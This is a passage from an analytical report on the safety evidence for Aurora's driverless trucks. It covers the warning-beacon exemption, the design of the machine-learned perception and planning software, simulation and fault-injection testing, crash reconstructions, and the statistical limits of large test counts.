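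CDLLife published parts of the comments on the new application. In them, the Texas Trucking Association argued that an exemption would let FMCSA monitor the lights and consider them for all trucks. OOIDA remained opposed, objecting that the evidence did not adequately cover the range of weather, lighting, traffic and road conditions (Cruz, 2026, *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*). Other groups said that hills, curves or the trailer itself could hide the lights.

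FMCSA granted the exemption anyway, effective from October 7, 2026, to October 7, 2031. It concluded that Aurora's studies and test data, together with the new requirements, supported a level of safety at least as high as that of traditional devices. Other companies can use the exemption on similar terms. The lights must now come on within five minutes, half the time the first waiver allowed. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* that autonomous trucking companies welcomed the decision, while OOIDA questioned its safety.

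The agency also emphasized that drivers would no longer have to walk into traffic to place triangles. In 2024 it had given this benefit little weight, because the companies wanted the exemption for trucks with nobody aboard or with people testing the lights. Aurora's new application also covered trucks with a human driver, who would benefit, but sparing drivers that walk does not make a truck with nobody aboard easier to see.

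### Other drivers and the minimal risk condition

FMCSA could use the companies' reports to investigate where trucks stop as well as how the lights perform. The first waiver required totals for how often the lights came on, how long they stayed on, the types of road and the reasons for the stops. Outsiders could use these figures to judge how often faults leave trucks on a highway shoulder instead of a frontage road, but companies could ask FMCSA to keep the information confidential.

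A better experiment would compare trucks using warning lights, triangles or only their hazard flashers, in clear weather and in fog. Researchers could repeat it after drivers had seen the lights regularly for a year. They would need to measure when drivers first noticed the truck, whether they realized it was stationary and whether they eventually moved over.

In October 2026 NHTSA proposed allowing blue-green lights that identify driverless operation, according to Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*. Drivers may soon have another signal to learn. The lights could help a police officer recognize that no driver is in control, but they would not show a motorist approaching at 70 miles per hour that the truck has stopped, which is what the motorist mainly needs to know.

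Aurora can test whether its trucks reach the shoulder and turn on their lights, but the remaining risk also depends on tired, distracted or speeding drivers, whom Aurora cannot control. Aurora therefore needs evidence about both the truck and those drivers' behavior to show that the truck has reached a minimal risk condition.

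## Design evidence on the machine-learned parts

A health check can confirm that a camera is sending data, but not that the software has interpreted the picture correctly. On Aurora's trucks, machine learning does most of that interpretation and much of the planning. Engineers train this software on examples instead of writing out its behavior, so a reviewer cannot check it by reading the code. Aurora's approach to this problem, which it calls "Verifiable AI", combines learned software with fixed rules and divides the driving task into steps whose results engineers can inspect.

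Most public information about the approach comes from Aurora's own engineering posts, which explain the design in some detail but contain few measurements.

### Learned parts and written rules

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, argues that written rules alone are not enough to drive a truck. *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) gives the example of a lane change, which is an easy decision when the next lane is empty. When the gap is small, the decision depends on whether the driver behind is slowing down to make room and how soon the truck must exit. Urmson considers such judgments too complex for a list of logical statements, so Aurora trains software to make them. Some traffic laws are clear enough to write down, and Aurora encodes these as invariants, fixed rules that the planner must always follow.

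| Part | What Aurora trains | What its engineers specify |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Networks that find, classify and track objects | Statistical methods for estimating an object's state |
| Forecasting | Predictions of what other road users will do | Which predictions the system must make |
| Planning | The score for each possible trajectory | Physical limits and invariants |
| Fault response | Perception that still works with sensors missing | The response to each failed health check |

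Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) gives the fullest account of the perception software. A layer called Mainline Perception identifies familiar objects such as vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. For each object, a neural network called S2A (sensor-to-adjustment) keeps correcting the estimated position, speed and orientation, using raw lidar, radar and camera data from a small area around the object.

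A second layer, the Remainder Explainer, handles sensor returns that Mainline Perception cannot classify. It determines whether they come from a physical obstacle and calculates a learned avoidance score from factors such as the object's size, likely material and motion. A truck may drive over a tumbleweed if it has no room to change lanes, but it must avoid a cinder block. Aurora reports that a truck near El Paso encountered a charred trailer, unlike anything in the training data, partly blocking its lane. The software gave the trailer a high score, and the truck steered around it.

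The software could mistake a strip of tire tread for a plastic bag when it assigns the avoidance score. Suppose the layer detects 99.9% of dangerous objects but gives 1% of those a harmless score. The truck would then respond correctly to only 98.9% of dangerous objects. The charred trailer is evidence that the method can work on an unfamiliar object. To judge how often it works, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous objects get low scores and how many harmless ones make a truck brake or swerve.

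Aurora compares its layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers holes in the others. The third layer, the Fault Management System, looks for degraded hardware and software, so it offers little protection when a neural network is running normally but misjudges an object. The other two layers use data from the same sensors, so thick dust could weaken both at once.

The same post fills a gap in Aurora's earlier accounts of fault handling by stating that an independent backup computer can take control and drive the truck to a stopping place if the main computer fails completely. Aurora also trains its perception software to cope with the loss of one or more sensors. The fault response depends partly on machine learning, because a truck that has lost a lidar can reach the shoulder safely only if its networks perform well on the remaining data. Aurora has not said whether the backup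 computer runs the same trained models as the main one. If it does, it will protect against a processor failure but repeat any misclassification.

### The proposer-ranker loop

Aurora's planner generates many possible trajectories, scores them and follows the best, a design that the company calls proposer-ranker. Drew Bagnell, the company's chief scientist, describes the loop in *AI Alignment* (2024):

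1. The proposer generates a broad set of trajectories. It leaves out any that a truck could not physically drive with its steering, throttle and brakes.
2. The ranker scores each trajectory in light of the surroundings, the truck's earlier decisions and the movements of other road users.
3. The truck begins to follow the trajectory with the best score.
4. New sensor data arrive and the loop starts again. It runs many times per second.

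Bagnell compares this to a language model choosing its next word, with the scene as the prompt and each trajectory as a word the model might produce.

Aurora enforces simple requirements when it proposes trajectories and more complex ones when it ranks them. Bagnell explains that it is hard to make generative models obey complex constraints, citing image generators that draw hands with the wrong number of fingers. Aurora therefore lets the proposer suggest a wide range of trajectories and relies on the ranker to reject unacceptable ones, such as those that avoid one expected collision by causing another.

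The ranker can choose only from the trajectories it receives. If the proposer leaves out the one safe path around an obstacle, even a perfect ranker will pick a worse one. Evidence about the scores is therefore incomplete without evidence that the proposals usually include a safe path. This matters most after a fault, when a blown tire or weak brakes may have changed what the truck can do.

### Learning the score from expert drivers

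Aurora trains the ranker mainly on recordings of expert human drivers. The method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, works backward from the experts' choices to a cost function that would explain them. It assumes that experts usually choose low-cost trajectories but do not always make the same choice. The probability that an expert would choose a particular trajectory is

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(−cost)

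To turn these values into probabilities, divide each by the sum for all the proposals. Suppose a truck approaching an intersection has three:

| Trajectory | Cost | exp(−cost) | Probability | Probability if an invariant rules out driving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1 | 0.368 | 71% | – |
| Brake gently | 2 | 0.135 | 26% | 88% |
| Brake hard | 4 | 0.018 | 4% | 12% |

The first column of probabilities adds up to 101% because of rounding. If the light is red, the invariant removes the first trajectory, and gentle braking becomes the best remaining choice. This example illustrates the principle Bagnell published. Aurora's code is private and may apply its rules differently.

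Training adjusts the cost function to make the experts' choices more probable. If the expert braked gently in this situation, the method lowers the cost of gentle braking and raises the costs of the alternatives, especially those to which it had wrongly assigned high probabilities. In the simplest version, each cost changes by the difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Gentle braking falls from 2 to about 1.26 and driving on rises from 1 to about 1.71, which raises the probability of gentle braking from 26% to 59%. A real system would adjust a network that calculates costs for many scenes, so one recording would have a much smaller effect.

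Each probability is relative to the other proposals. Costs of 101, 102 and 104 would give the same percentages as 1, 2 and 4, even if all three trajectories were terrible. A high probability is therefore no evidence that a trajectory is safe. The planner also needs an absolute limit on cost, or another way to recognize that every option is bad.

Recordings of expert drivers also have gaps. Few drivers have met a vehicle coming the wrong way on an interstate, and those who have may have reacted badly. Bagnell says that engineers can write an invariant for such cases, or people can mark which of two trajectories they prefer in simulated scenes. The second method is closely related to the human feedback that developers use to train chatbots.

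Another problem is that a small mistake can take a truck into a position that an expert would never have reached, where the recordings provide little guidance. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, lists DAgger among the core techniques for learning to drive. In this method, experts show what to do in situations that the learner has got itself into. Faults create the same difficulty because ordinary recordings show healthy trucks. Aurora therefore presumably needs special data to teach its planner to drive a damaged truck to the shoulder.

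### Checking one prediction at a time

Some developers have tried to train a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Bagnell reports that Aurora built and tested such systems before settling on a design with separate, meaningful predictions inside it, such as the color of a light or the likely path of a car.

Bagnell illustrates the advantage of separate predictions with a truck that fails to move at a green light. Engineers can check whether the truck missed the light, misread its color, predicted that another car would run a red light or made a poor decision from correct information. They can then fix the faulty step and test it again. If the truck used a pure end-to-end network, they could only collect more examples, retrain the network and hope that the problem was gone.

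According to Bagnell, verifying this design requires "exponentially smaller" quantities of data because engineers do not have to test every combination of circumstances. Suppose a scene has six features, such as the light's color, the weather and the position of the nearest car, and each has ten variants. That makes a million possible scenes but only 60 variants. A seventh feature would raise the totals to ten million scenes and 70 variants.

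The reduction depends on being able to examine each step's errors separately. That requires the light reader to work equally well whatever the other vehicles are doing, but a tall truck can hide part of a signal or reflect the sun into the camera. There are 1,500 combinations of variants to consider if pairs of features can interact, and 20,000 if groups of three can. Both numbers are far below a million, so the argument still holds in a weaker form, but engineers have to find out which features interact.

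The comparison is also a little unfair to end-to-end networks. A tester can estimate how often a system fails by drawing scenes at random from the conditions it will face. The number of scenes needed depends on the failure rate the tester wants to rule out, regardless of how many scenes are possible. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 tests without an error, whether the system only reads lights or does all the driving. Separate predictions mainly make errors easier to find and fix, and tests for each part easier to collect.

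A success rate for single images can also mislead because consecutive errors are more dangerous than isolated ones. If a network misses an object in one frame, the planner can usually make up for it in the next. If it misses the same object for two seconds, a truck at 65 miles per hour travels 58 meters without reacting. Suppose the network processes ten frames per second and misses 1% of objects in each. Two seconds of continuous misses would practically never happen if the errors were independent, but an object looks much the same from one frame to the next, so whatever caused the first miss is likely to cause others. Aurora would need to measure how long its errors last as well as how often they occur.

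Forecasts are harder to check than the color of a traffic light, because a car given a 10% chance of changing lanes may change lanes without proving the forecast wrong. Engineers therefore have to examine many forecasts together. Out of 10,000 independent events that the system rated 1% likely, about 100 should happen, give or take 20.

Other drivers react to what the truck does. Aurora describes its planner as "interleaved forecasting and learned decision-making", which suggests the forecasts depend on what the truck might do. If the truck stayed in its lane during a recorded drive, the recording cannot show whether the car beside it would have made room for a merge. Engineers can simulate the merge, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated car behaves.

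Aurora acknowledges in a 2026 post that separate checks are insufficient. It writes that a slight change in a distant object's estimated position could change which side the truck passes it on. The company therefore tests its perception software both alone and with the planner. Doing both is sensible, but it reduces the data savings from separate testing, because tests of the whole system must again cover many combinations.

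Engineers can sometimes inspect a prediction without being able to explain it. In a footnote, Bagnell compares the software to a person who can report having thought the light was red but cannot really explain why. If engineers trace a failure to the network that reads traffic lights, they may still have to collect more data and retrain it without knowing exactly what went wrong inside, which is a smaller version of the end-to-end problem. The footnote also allows for "implicit" predictions, in which the network represents a light's color in its internal numbers without outputting it. Engineers would need another tool to read those numbers, and that tool could make mistakes.

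Aurora gets the correct answers for its tests by labeling recordings with an offline version of its driving software, which can use later data to identify objects. A shape that is unclear at 400 meters, for example, may be obvious at 50. Human experts then check the labels. However, the offline and on-board versions may miss the same things. If both overlook the same kind of debris, and the human reviewers do too, the test will count the miss as a correct result.

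### Waymo's different choice

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has moved toward fewer and larger models. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a system of many specialized modules as "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale. Larger models can learn from the data which details matter, without relying on an engineer's assumptions. Bagnell, by contrast, argues that clear intermediate predictions give small teams definite targets and let them work faster.

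Aurora and Waymo agree that a single network without outside checks is too risky. Waymo adds a separate on-board layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Aurora puts the corresponding rules inside the planner, according to its posts. A separate checker can catch a programming error in the planner that an internal rule might miss. But if it uses the same perception software, it will approve a path through an object that the software failed to detect. Waymo calls its checker independent and also "AI-based", so Waymo must verify a learned component in the checker too.

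Waymo has far more driverless experience than Aurora, which gives its view some weight. But its mileage doesn't settle the argument, because the company changed its software, sensors and operating areas while accumulating it. Waymo also drives cars, which can stop in a much shorter distance than trucks if a model makes a late correction.

### What an invariant can guarantee

Aurora uses "invariant" roughly as computer scientists do, for a property that stays true while a program runs. Bagnell's example is that the truck will not leave the roadway. If the truck is on the roadway now, and every trajectory it selects stays on the roadway until the next selection, then it never leaves.

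That reasoning is about the road as the planner represents it, so it applies to the real truck only if the perceived edge of the road is in the right place and the truck follows the planned path accurately. Suppose a truck 8.5 feet wide pulls onto a shoulder 10 feet wide, but the software places the outer edge two feet too far to the right. If the truck centers itself on the perceived shoulder, its right side will be about three inches beyond the real edge, even though the planner followed its rule.

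If the perception software reads a red light as green, the planner can send the truck through the intersection without breaking its rule against running red lights. An automatic count of violations based on the truck's own perception would miss this one. To find the error, Aurora would have to compare the truck's behavior with an independent record of the light.

A map can help because it stores the locations of the road and the traffic lights. But maps go out of date, and *The Future of AI in Self-Driving* (Anderson, 2024) explains that when the map and the surroundings differ, the truck acts on its own observations. This is the right policy in a work zone where a crew has moved the lanes, but it also means the truck relies most on learned perception where the road is least familiar.

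Aurora has also begun to automate its mapping. According to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), algorithms in the cloud now use Aurora's Verifiable AI systems to generate parts of the map from collected data. Automation should help Aurora open routes faster and keep its maps current. But if similar models generate the map and interpret the road, both may make the same error, such as misplacing a faded edge line, and comparing the map with what the truck perceives would not reveal it.

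Writing the rule itself can be difficult. Urmson cites the Texas traffic code, which excludes the shoulder from its definition of a roadway. A planner that applied this definition literally could never pull over after a fault, so Aurora must use a broader definition or make an exception for emergencies. Red lights have exceptions too. When a police officer waves traffic through, the software has to recognize the officer and interpret the gesture. Each exception makes a fixed rule depend on more learned predictions.

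Invariants can also conflict, and the truck still has to act when every proposed trajectory breaks at least one. For example, it might be able to avoid a stopped car only by scraping a guardrail. A strict reading of the rule against introducing a new collision would forbid this, even though hitting the guardrail would usually be better than hitting the car. Aurora has not published the order of priority among its invariants.

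Even with these limits, invariants prevent the planner from copying bad habits in the training data, such as rolling through stop signs, which Urmson mentions as common human behavior. Engineers can also test a written rule against a huge number of simulated inputs and correct it directly if it fails. This supports the claim that the planner will obey the rule if perception is correct and the truck can follow the plan. The safety case needs other evidence for both conditions.

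### BeSafe and the search for unknown dangers

Aurora looks for weaknesses in working software with its Behavior Safety Analysis Framework (BeSafe). This is the company's version of SOTIF analysis, which sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that exceed the system's limits and lead to hazardous behavior. Low sun behind a traffic light could be one.

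Engineers use simulation, testing, brainstorming, road data and crash reconstructions to find these conditions. When they have shown that a change to the system makes a known unsafe scenario safe, they move it to the known and safe area.

Aurora keeps its trucks off icy roads, so it does not need to train a network to drive on ice, but safety then depends on correctly judging whether a road is free of ice. A bridge can freeze while the road on either side is only wet, so a truck already on its way also needs a way to detect ice.

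In Aurora's windmill-blade example, software whose developers never considered oversized loads might track the truck carrying a blade but misjudge how far the blade extends behind it. The Remainder Explainer should reduce such errors because it can react to a solid object without identifying it. It helps less when the danger comes from how an object moves. A long blade swings outward as the truck turns, and a planner must predict that movement as well as detect the blade.

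Machine learning makes it harder to keep a scenario in the safe area. The effects of correcting one written rule are often easy to trace, but retraining a network changes many of its internal values at once, so a new version may handle blades better and crouching pedestrians worse. Bagnell says that Aurora uses data to check for such regressions. An outsider would want to know how many of the known scenarios the company repeats before each release.

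Aurora says BeSafe produces a "comprehensive" accounting of triggering conditions. No list can be shown to contain every unknown danger, but a statistical method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed can estimate how fast new ones will appear. If five kinds of dangerous scenario each occur exactly once in a million miles of driving, the estimated rate of new kinds is five per million miles. If the number seen only once falls as the mileage grows, the search is making progress. The estimate assumes that engineers notice every dangerous scenario and that conditions stay the same, so a new route or season would require a new estimate. Aurora could publish this figure without revealing details of its software.

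New routes test the learned parts in particular. Aurora wrote in its shareholder letter that the system was "sufficiently generalized" to begin expanding across the Sun Belt in 2026. Generalization means performing well on data the system did not train on. The best evidence would be a comparison of its error rates on an established route and on a new one, before any recordings from the new route entered the training set.

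### Standards for machine learning

Older safety standards fit learned software poorly. Under ISO 26262, engineers can trace a safety requirement to the code that fulfills it, but no single one of a neural network's millions of parameters corresponds to "detect a pedestrian". Newer documents also cover the data and the training process.

UL 4600, the voluntary standard for autonomous vehicle safety cases, includes requirements for machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is about the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out how to build the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component.

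| | Data | Trained model | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Argue that the training and test data are acceptable | Argue that the design and training are acceptable and that the model tolerates variation in its inputs | Ensure that changes in learned behavior do not undermine the safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for datasets and manage them over their lifetime | Derive requirements from vehicle safety, analyze possible errors, and verify the result | Monitor the system in use and reassess its safety |
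| AMLAS | Justify that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Show that the model meets its safety requirements on data kept separate from development | Test the model within the whole system and watch for errors and broken assumptions |

AMLAS gives the most specific account of how the argument fits together. For a network that reads traffic lights, engineers would start from the requirement that the truck stop at red lights and work out how reliably, and from what distance, the network must recognize red. They would then justify the training data, including enough examples with low sun, rain and partly hidden signals. After training, a separate team would test the network on examples the developers had not used. Finally, engineers would install the network in the truck and check that the rest of the system responds correctly to the network's remaining errors.

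None of the three documents sets a universal error limit. A company could follow all of them and still choose a weak target, so the target and the reasons for it matter as much as conformance.

Aurora's public claims show little about how it applies these ideas. The top claim of its framework, the five principles and the 14 published claims about faults do not mention machine learning. A claim such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe during nominal operation" covers the learned parts, since the truck cannot drive without them, but it does not show whether Aurora has separate claims about training data, independent testing or retraining.

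Beuse and Lieu list machine-learning assurance among the topics that industry standards cover. They also explain that Aurora's claim about following industry standards names none of them so that the company can replace an outdated standard without rewriting its argument. This is reasonable for a claim that must last for years, and ISO/PAS 8800 did not yet exist when they wrote. The company could still publish a separate, current list of the machine-learning standards it follows and any parts it has decided not to apply.

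Aurora hired Edge Case in early 2026 to audit the safety case itself, which TÜV SÜD had not examined in its earlier audit of Aurora's safety management. After a three-month audit, Edge Case (2026) announced that the case was well structured, consistent with industry best practices and actively maintained. The auditors reviewed the structure of the entire case and chose a sample of its claims to evaluate. They compared Aurora's work with UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other guidance. Edge Case did not name a standard specifically for machine learning in the announcement, though an assessment against UL 4600 could have covered the subject.

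The audit is better evidence than Aurora's own assurance, but its public summary gives no results for the learned parts. The sample is also a limitation, because if five of 460 claims had weak evidence, a random sample of 50 would miss all five about 56% of the time. Experienced auditors would presumably select the riskiest claims instead, and a list of the selected claims would show whether they did. Urmson also sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case states that he has no role in choosing projects or influencing what reports say, but the connection makes it more important to publish the findings in detail.

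Aurora's engineers published the main posts on the ranker and its training in 2024. Aurora (2026) has since announced a second-generation system with new hardware and "advanced software" in its results for the second quarter of 2026, so the trucks now on the road may score trajectories differently.

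## Evidence from simulation, tracks and injected faults

Aurora's engineers deliberately create faults, a method they call fault injection, to test whether a truck responds as the company's design documents describe. They tested the Fault Management System (FMS) in simulation first, then on closed tracks and, from June 2022, on public highways in Texas.

### Faults injected on Texas highways

Two vehicle operators rode in the cab during these highway tests. In the lidar test that Aurora describes, one of them used the truck's autonomy interface to cut off the data from the front center lidar. The FMS located the loss, and the truck turned on its hazard lights, slowed, found a wide enough shoulder and stopped. An operator then merged it back into traffic.

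Aurora's trucks completed dozens of these tests every day. In its July 2022 announcement, Aurora emphasized that the truck pulled over without any human involvement, although it still needed a person to merge back into traffic. From December 2022, the truck could merge by itself, so a test could run from the fault to the return to traffic.

These tests are some of the best evidence for Aurora's claims about faults, because each one covers the whole chain of detection, decision, planning and steering, on a real road among drivers who do not know about the test. But Aurora has not published how often the trucks succeeded. At three dozen tests a day, a fleet would complete 9,000 in 250 days. Aurora's public statements are consistent with a 99% success rate, which would mean 90 failures in those 9,000 tests, and with a 99.9% rate, which would mean nine.

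The mix of faults is also unknown, because Aurora says only that the artificial faults varied in severity and significance. A health check can detect a complete loss of data much more easily than a misaligned lidar or a loose connector that fails for a second at a time. An operator can't use a software switch to make a truck pull to one side, as it would after a front tire bursts, so engineers have to create faults like that physically, preferably on a track.

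Operators also choose when to start a test. A responsible operator would not disable a lidar on a long bridge without a shoulder or beside a line of merging cars, but a real fault could happen in either place. So even a published success rate would probably overstate how well the trucks handle real faults, unless Aurora adjusted for the places and traffic its operators avoided.

Aurora has published nothing about tests in which two faults occur at the same time. At three dozen tests a day, it would take 38 years to try every pair of faults on a 1,000-item checklist once. Engineers would have to choose the most dangerous pairs to test on the road and test most of the others in simulation.

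Injected faults also cannot show how often real ones occur. Aurora has durability tests for that. Its *Second Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) reported that PACCAR had put a Kenworth cab carrying Aurora's hardware through the equivalent of 1.5 million miles, and that the hardware still worked fully at the end. This is encouraging, but a test of one cab cannot show how much quality varies between sets of hardware.

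### Three sources of simulated scenarios

Aurora drives the vast majority of its test miles in simulation, using software that it calls the Virtual Testing Suite. Its engineers get scenarios from three sources, depending on how often the trucks meet an event on the road:

| How often trucks meet the event | Source of the scenario | What the engineers do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly | Recordings from Aurora's trucks | Turn it into a simulation |
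| Rarely | Recordings from Aurora's trucks | Simulate it, then vary the details |
| Never so far | Crash types listed by NHTSA | Build it from scratch, then vary the details |

Aurora was creating tens of thousands of tests for rare and unseen events in mid-2023. One scenario in Beuse's slides has a vehicle stopped in the truck's lane. Its variations change the vehicle's position, put traffic cones on one or both sides, add moving traffic to the left, or change the curve of the road.

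NHTSA's list lets Aurora check the scenarios its engineers think of against an outside source. Aurora says the list reflects every type of collision in police reports. The 2007 edition that Aurora cites has 37 scenarios, which NHTSA compiled from crashes involving at least one light vehicle, such as a car or pickup. It may therefore give too little weight to crashes that involve only a truck, such as a rollover on an exit ramp. It also describes crashes involving human drivers, so it cannot include any that happen only because a truck has no driver.

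Engineers test perception by checking whether new software finds and identifies a labeled object, such as debris in the lane, in a recording. They test the planner by comparing its choices, such as when to begin a right turn, with those of expert drivers. In fully synthetic tests, the software runs in a virtual world where other vehicles can respond to it.

A recorded drive is realistic, but it can't change in response to new software. If the software brakes earlier than the recorded truck did, the rest of the sensor data come from places where the truck would no longer be. A synthetic world can respond to what the truck does, but the result depends on how well engineers have modeled the sensors, the truck and the other drivers.

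Aurora also simulates what would have happened if an operator had not taken over. The result can affect the Autonomy Performance Indicator, a road statistic that the company reports to investors. The indicator is the percentage of miles on the launch route that needed no on-site help, and it stood at 97% in the second quarter of 2023. Miles where an operator helped still count as successful if Aurora's analysis, including simulation, found the help unnecessary. This is reasonable, because cautious operators sometimes intervene when they don't need to. But a simulator that overestimates how well the trucks drive would also inflate the indicator.

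### How a simulated test passes

Engineers define a minimum expected response for each scenario and compare the truck's actual response with it. In the example of the vehicle stopped in the lane, Beuse's slides show the minimum as a red box and the simulated truck in blue.

A truck can pass a test even if it crashes, provided another driver made the collision inevitable. Aurora then expects the truck to reduce the harm, for example by dodging or by lowering the speed of impact, which is all a human driver could do. But Aurora has not published the minimum responses it requires or its test for whether a collision was avoidable. If it defines "unavoidable" too broadly, some failures would count as passes.

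Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan published a much more explicit rule in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 basic abilities, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. They used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to work out how hard human drivers brake in response. They then generated cases of low, medium and high risk, leaving out those that would require harder braking than any human had managed. The system ran each case three times and failed an ability if it had a collision in any run, and it passed 6 of the 14.

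Three runs are few for a system whose behavior varies between runs. If the software caused a collision in 10% of runs of a case, it would still complete three runs without one 73% of the time. A rule that counts only collisions also rewards excessive caution. Autoware.Universe passed the cut-in test although it overreacted in 81% of cases. A heavy truck that brakes too hard for every car that cuts in could cause a crash behind it. Aurora's minimum response would not catch this problem unless its engineers also set a maximum.

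### What test tracks add

Test tracks let Aurora stage events that are too rare or too dangerous to look for on public roads. Its main example is a person crouching or lying in the road. Someone crouching is harder to detect than someone standing, and someone lying down is harder still, but the trucks almost never encounter either on a highway. Aurora has collected track data on people lying parallel to the lane, across it and diagonally. Its engineers can use this real sensor data to train the perception software and to check whether their simulated scenarios are realistic.

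Reporters have seen some track tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tractor-trailers with no one aboard* (2024) describes an empty truck in Pittsburgh that detected a trash can in one lane and a tire in another from a quarter of a mile away. It signaled in less than a second and moved into the clear lane. Dayton Daily News (2024) adds that the trucks avoided simulated pedestrians and a horse, but at only 35 miles per hour.

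At 35 miles per hour, a truck takes about 26 seconds to cover a quarter of a mile. At 65, it takes about 14 seconds and has about three and a half times as much energy to shed before it stops. So the demonstration is good evidence that the sensors can find such objects at long range, but weaker evidence that the truck can avoid them on an interstate. Aurora says it uses other tracks for high-speed tests but has published no results from them. The safety engineer Philip Koopman said in the same newspaper report that the developers seemed to be trying to do the right thing, but that "the devil is in the details".

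### The fatal crashes between Dallas and Houston

For its best-known simulation study, Aurora collected the available details of fatal collisions involving a tractor-trailer between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022 and found 32. In 29 of them, it judged that the Aurora Driver could have been operating the vehicle that set off the crash. It recreated those 29 collisions in simulation with the Aurora Driver operating that vehicle. Beuse (2023), in *Preventing fatal collisions*, reports that none of them would have occurred.

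Aurora's engineers then varied the speeds and positions of the vehicles. Beuse says the results were consistently strong, and similar on the route between Fort Worth and El Paso, but gives no figures for either. According to Transport Topics, Aurora has also simulated crashes that led to large court judgments against trucking companies.

The 29 crashes are a useful test because they were real fatal crashes, rather than scenarios Aurora invented, on the road where the company planned to operate. Many fatal crashes have causes that a computer should avoid, such as fatigue, distraction and speeding, so it would be worrying if the software had failed in many of the 29.

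But "initiating vehicle" may not always mean the truck. In the federal Large Truck Crash Causation Study, investigators attributed the critical error to the truck or its driver in 44% of crashes between a truck and a passenger vehicle. At that rate, trucks would have initiated about 14 of the 32 crashes. The caption to one of Aurora's simulations describes the Aurora Driver stopping before a crash "with the truck", which suggests it had replaced a different vehicle. If so, part of the result shows what would happen if Aurora's software also drove the cars. Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023) reports only that the 29 cases were relevant to Aurora's commercial operations. A list of the vehicles that Aurora replaced in its simulations would show which of them were trucks.

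The reconstructions also depend on incomplete records. A police report may give the positions of the vehicles after a crash, but it rarely contains the exact speed and path of each one in the ten seconds before. In a disclaimer to *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024), a later study of 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in California, Aurora explains that it used and varied details from police reports, so the simulations may differ from the original crashes. In one case, a passenger vehicle had hit a person standing beside a disabled vehicle. Aurora made the task harder by having its truck merge from a ramp at the same time, so the simulation no longer reproduced the crash.

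For California, Aurora put its system in the place of different vehicles, including ones that had to react to someone else's mistake, and concluded that the system would not have caused any of the fatal collisions. This finding is also more modest, because a truck can meet that standard and still be in a fatal crash that another driver causes.

Aurora ran the Dallas–Houston study itself and has not published the individual reconstructions, so outsiders cannot repeat it. Aurora first announced the result in August 2023, about 20 months before the driverless launch. In its 2025 safety report, the company presents the study as part of the validation for launch but does not state whether engineers repeated it with the launch software.

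The study's most serious limit is that it includes only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid. It leaves out the far more numerous situations that human drivers handle without trouble, such as driving past a plastic bag or through a cloud of dust, where software might make a mistake that no person would. A truck that avoided all 29 crashes would get a perfect score in this study, even if it caused 30 new ones and was therefore more dangerous than the human drivers.

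### What 2.7 million tests can prove

In May 2025, PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because of prototype parts in the truck. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Urmson (2025) argued that safe operation did not require a person there, citing "nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests" in the safety case.

Urmson did not explain what counts as one test, which could be a simulation lasting a few seconds, a run on a track or a repeat of an old test with new software. The average is about 270 tests per requirement, but some requirements may have had thousands and others only one. Urmson also did not say how many tests the system passed, and Aurora's process allows the Safety Review Board to accept the risk from a failed requirement.

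It is tempting to turn such a large number into a failure rate. The usual method is the rule of three, which applies when a system has had no failures. Suppose the chance of failure in each test is *p* and the tests are independent. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

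*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of recording no failures, which is why statisticians call this a 95% confidence limit.

With 2.7 million tests, the limit would be about one failure in 900,000. With 29 reconstructed crashes, it would be about one in ten, so a system that avoided every crash in a random sample of that size could still fail to avoid a tenth of such crashes. If the 2.7 million tests were spread evenly across requirements, each requirement would have 270 tests, and passing all of them would only show that its failure rate was below about 1.1%.

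Even if the trucks had passed every test, the figure of one in 900,000 would be wrong for several reasons, one of which is that the tests are not independent. A simulated truck that can stop for a vehicle in its lane will probably also stop if an engineer moves the vehicle a meter. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 10,000 scenes with 270 variations each, and that results within a scene had a correlation of 0.5. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, these tests would be equivalent to about 20,000 independent ones, and the limit would be one failure in about 6,600.

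An error in the simulator can affect every scene. If the simulator makes wet brakes work too well, the truck may pass a million simulated braking tests because of that one error. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, concludes that tests with shared modeling errors cannot count as independent evidence. Running more of them reduces the random error in the estimate but does not correct the modeling error.

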